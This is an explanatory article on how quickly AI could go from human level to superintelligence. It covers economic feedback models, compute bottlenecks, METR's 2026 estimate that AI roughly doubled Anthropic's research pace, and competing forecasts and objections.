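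Taken at face value, the answers imply that superintelligence would arrive roughly two decades after HLMI. A straight line between the two median probabilities reaches 50% about 19 years after HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's survey and about 24 years after in the 2023 survey.

### How AI research could feed on itself

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Newer versions of the argument replace "intelligence" with the efficiency of AI software, which researchers can try to measure. Software efficiency doubles when new algorithms reach the same performance with half the computation.

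*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, combines software and hardware in one measure called "effective compute". The difference in effective compute between two models is how much more computation developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older one's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. A developer who doubles both the computation and the efficiency of the algorithms has four times the effective compute.

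The usual model of the feedback comes from the economics of research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses this form, with software efficiency written here as *S*:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=\theta\,S^{-\beta}\,I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, *I* is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, so when λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

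While people do the research, *I* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* grows in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The table works this out for λ = 1. It assumes, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes three months.

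| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 6 years 2 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into less than 28 months, but real software would reach a limit first, because every program needs some computation.

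The table shows a less dramatic difference between values of *r* below and above 1 than people suggest when they treat 1 as the border between ordinary progress and an explosion. At 0.8, progress keeps slowing down, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about six years. At 1.2, the same gain takes more than a year and a half. The starting pace matters just as much, since every time in the last column would be four times as long if the first doubling took a year. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so estimating the length of takeoff from the model requires a further guess.

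### The evidence on *r*

Measuring *r* for the leading AI companies would require years of data on their research effort and its results, which they keep mostly private. Economists have instead studied research on other kinds of software. The Google DeepMind paper describes a study by Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed of these studies, and reports that returns may be high enough for growth to accelerate but that the evidence is inconclusive.

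A September 2026 review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, is slightly more favourable to the idea. It finds that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that this conclusion rests on limited data and simplified models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and calls for targeted experiments. One reader doubted that such experiments were the right approach and suggested studying what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job.

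Several papers that point to a value above 1 rely on the same evidence. Two of the main ones, both by Tom Davidson and co-workers, draw heavily on a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had collected its own data.

### The limit from computing power

The model above counts only the researchers. In practice they also need chips to test their ideas, and a company can't copy chips as it copies software. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on how well research labour can replace computation in experiments:

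- If labour can replace computation easily, an explosion requires *r* above 1, as before.
- In the standard intermediate case, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of the research input.
- If labour is a poor replacement, the supply of chips caps progress however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then happens only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have caused one without AI.

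Ryan Greenblatt's model of AI research, which Tadepalli uses, belongs to the intermediate case. In it, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With these exponents and a fixed stock of chips, an explosion requires *r* above about 1.8 (1/0.55). An *r* of 1.2 is no longer enough, because each doubling then takes about 1.22 times as long as the last.

Better algorithms could loosen this limit, because they also reduce the computation that experiments need. Halving it would let the same chips run twice as many experiments. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers may have to test them at close to full size. The September review concludes from the limited data that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do.

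Tasks that AI can't yet do also limit how fast research can go. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times faster. The review finds indirect evidence that such tasks need not prevent an explosion if AI automates them quickly enough.

Developers also have to train a new model before they can benefit from most improvements to the training method. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, added this delay to their forecasting model in August 2026, which lowered the model's estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff.

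### Davidson's takeoff models

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes two kinds of takeoff model that Davidson has built. His 2023 model is the broader one and covers hardware research, rising spending on chips and the partial automation of research. Partial automation matters because AI starts to speed up research while people still do much of the work, so progress is already faster when AI reaches human level and the step to superintelligence begins.

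The newer model leaves out hardware growth and covers software in more detail. It starts when AI can do all AI research and development, and estimates the initial speed-up, the returns to further research and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. Davidson gives about a 60% probability that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% probability that it would compress more than ten.

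A "year of progress" means the progress made in a year at recent rates, from better software and more computing power combined. In the explosion, better software alone would produce that much progress. Three years is less than the time between GPT-4 and the systems of late 2026. These estimates are Davidson's judgements, informed by the model, and they leave about a 40% chance that full automation would bring less than three years of progress within a year. How many years of progress it takes to get from human level to superintelligence is a separate question.

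### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Until recently, debates about takeoff relied mostly on models and surveys. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed internal results for released and unreleased AI models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

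The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index and compared the rate since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The figures below come from Lorica and from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
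| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate how much faster Anthropic is improving at open-ended work.

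Unreleased models strengthen the case that the acceleration is real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise progressed at the old rate. The results of internal models don't fit that reading. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for AI that improves AI.)

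METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The public has some evidence for the faster pace but must largely rely on METR's account of the cause, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it.

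Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

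Research speeds up whenever AI takes over more of the work, even if *r* is below 1, but in that case the speedup fades as ideas get harder to find. A doubled pace therefore does not by itself show that an explosion has begun. The September review judged that AI's effect on research productivity had not reached the level needed for an explosion but was probably approaching it. METR's estimate of the pace can't show whether Anthropic has reached that level, and the pace in 2027 will be better evidence.

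### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers to double the company's progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the published version. Her reasoning has three stages:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. They must improve three times as fast if they used to provide half of all progress, or two and a half times as fast if they used to provide two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
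2. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, doubling the output through labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. After several months at that pace, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps ten times.

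She means that each researcher gets as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten. That is a bigger gain than ten assistants would usually bring, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Her estimate is close to the speedup of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff reported in an informal poll in October. If the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

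Lifland and colleagues drew similar conclusions four days later. They forecast two stages:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers. This is the stage that all the forecasters now expect in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work down.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all office work. Their probabilities that it will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

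The second stage is close to superintelligence but may not meet Nick Bostrom's definition, because the AI need only be slightly better than the best experts. Such an AI would easily meet the expert panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which the median date is 2050.

The group used several methods to date the first stage.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
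| Extend the recent rate of progress in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does or leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
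| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within about a year of one another, but several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff reported about their own work. A mistake in either source would move many of the dates together.

The earliest date, February 2027, may rest on a faulty model. Lifland and colleagues take METR's findings to mean that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. To get February 2027, they kept only the few runs that matched the new estimate. But if the speed-up did happen, a model that gave it so low a chance may well be wrong, and the remaining runs are then a poor guide. When the group also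 required runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later. In their post, they explore why the model failed but reach no strong conclusions.

Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high. Someone who trusted the model in August should have been somewhat suspicious of a result so unlikely under that model, especially since METR itself would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 times.

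### Tadepalli's objections

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first published an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings, but within weeks he had second thoughts. He makes four main objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

He argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from a superhuman researcher to an AI that beats top experts at everything as one more research problem, which faster research would solve sooner. Many people who expect superintelligence much later disagree. They think developers will need data from other fields and from tasks with no clear measure of success, which a faster AI researcher can't simply produce. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, though he says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. METR's report isn't evidence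 for or against it.

This is a strong objection to the forecast of 35% to 65% but a weak one to the forecast of a superhuman researcher. It also fits AI's uneven progress so far, which has been fastest where a computer can check the answers.

Tadepalli's second objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experimental compute. He thinks Anthropic has probably expanded its experimental compute faster than usual to keep up with its more productive researchers. In Greenblatt's model, if a company's experimental compute grows at twice its usual rate, overall progress becomes 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That would account for only about a quarter of the acceleration METR measured. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to matter as much as AI, but then it must have grown at more than twice its usual rate, or the acceleration must be smaller than METR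 thinks. METR's published findings don't settle whether either is the case.

If he is right, Anthropic's progress has not slowed, but keeping up the pace requires ever more chips. Short estimates of takeoff time depend on software improving itself without waiting for new factories and data centres.

Tadepalli's third point concerns the size of the speed-up that staff reported. He had earlier calculated that AI must make researchers about seven times as fast to explain the acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, that speed-up is worth about eleven times the computing power (7^(0.55/0.45) ≈ 10.8). The model therefore implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its best AI models, and would also rather fire 98% of its researchers than lose those models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

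OpenAI asked its own researchers similar questions. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its people to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times for researchers and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress. GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the answers measure what newer models add, not the total effect of AI. Tadepalli accepts that the total effect is larger, but thinks it is nowhere near seven times. He also suspects that people exaggerate when they report such multiples. He wrote his account of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a working week without AI, but that was one unusual burst of work.

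Tadepalli's last objection is that if private access to better AI now determined who leads, companies with the best internal models should pull away from the rest. Instead, Google DeepMind, which seemed to have fallen behind by the spring of 2026, largely closed the gap in public models with Gemini 4. This is only modest evidence, since DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models, and a company can catch up in other ways, such as by spending more or copying methods that work.

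### People and institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. One of their examples is the clinical trials that hold up new drugs. They want researchers to ask whether testing itself could become faster, for instance through simulation, rather than simply accept the delay.

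Most of this concerns the effects of superintelligence, so it is compatible with a short takeoff. A system could greatly exceed the best people in virtually every cognitive domain years before hospitals, courts and companies changed how they work. Under the surveys' definitions, superintelligence would arrive as soon as that system existed. Slow institutions would delay takeoff itself only where AI developers depend on them for things such as power stations, chip factories or data from medical trials.

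Kapoor and colleagues also object that most tests of whether AI can improve itself use tasks with easily checked answers. They see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers on open-ended AI problems, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. METR had similarly poor results when it asked models to design tests of AI. Choosing which problem to work on and judging whether a result matters are large parts of a researcher's job, so an AI that can't do them is not yet close to replacing the best human researchers. Not long ago, AI couldn't prove famous theorems either, though a computer can check a proof but not whether a paper is interesting.

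### The forecasters' record

Takeoff has not happened, so forecasts of its length, including the survey respondents' answers, are untested. The closest question with any result is how much AI would be speeding up AI research by late 2026.

If METR's estimate is right, most of the specialists were too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are usually among the earliest, had a model that gave less than a 4% chance of what METR then seemed to find. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been announcing such a speed-up for some time.

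This verdict depends on the size of AI's contribution, which is disputed. If it is nearer to Tadepalli's lower figures, Greenblatt was about right and the people who changed their minds in November overreacted. Forecasters have rarely had to argue about the outcome of a forecast, because earlier milestones such as benchmark scores were public.

The record of *AI 2027* shows the same problem. In August, *AI 2027* judged that events overall were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. In November, it judged that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The November judgement covers only that speed-up and depends on METR's estimate of something outsiders can't observe directly.

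AI has had small effects on employment and output so far, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' view. Most other forecasters, including some who think superintelligence is close, also expected small effects, so this evidence doesn't favour either side.

The forecast for the end of 2027 will be a better test, though it will produce stronger evidence if it comes true than if it doesn't. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything by then, and another gives 3%. If it happens, the evidence will favour the first person by about 17 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the second by only about 2 to 1, and by less if governments or companies have deliberately slowed the work down.
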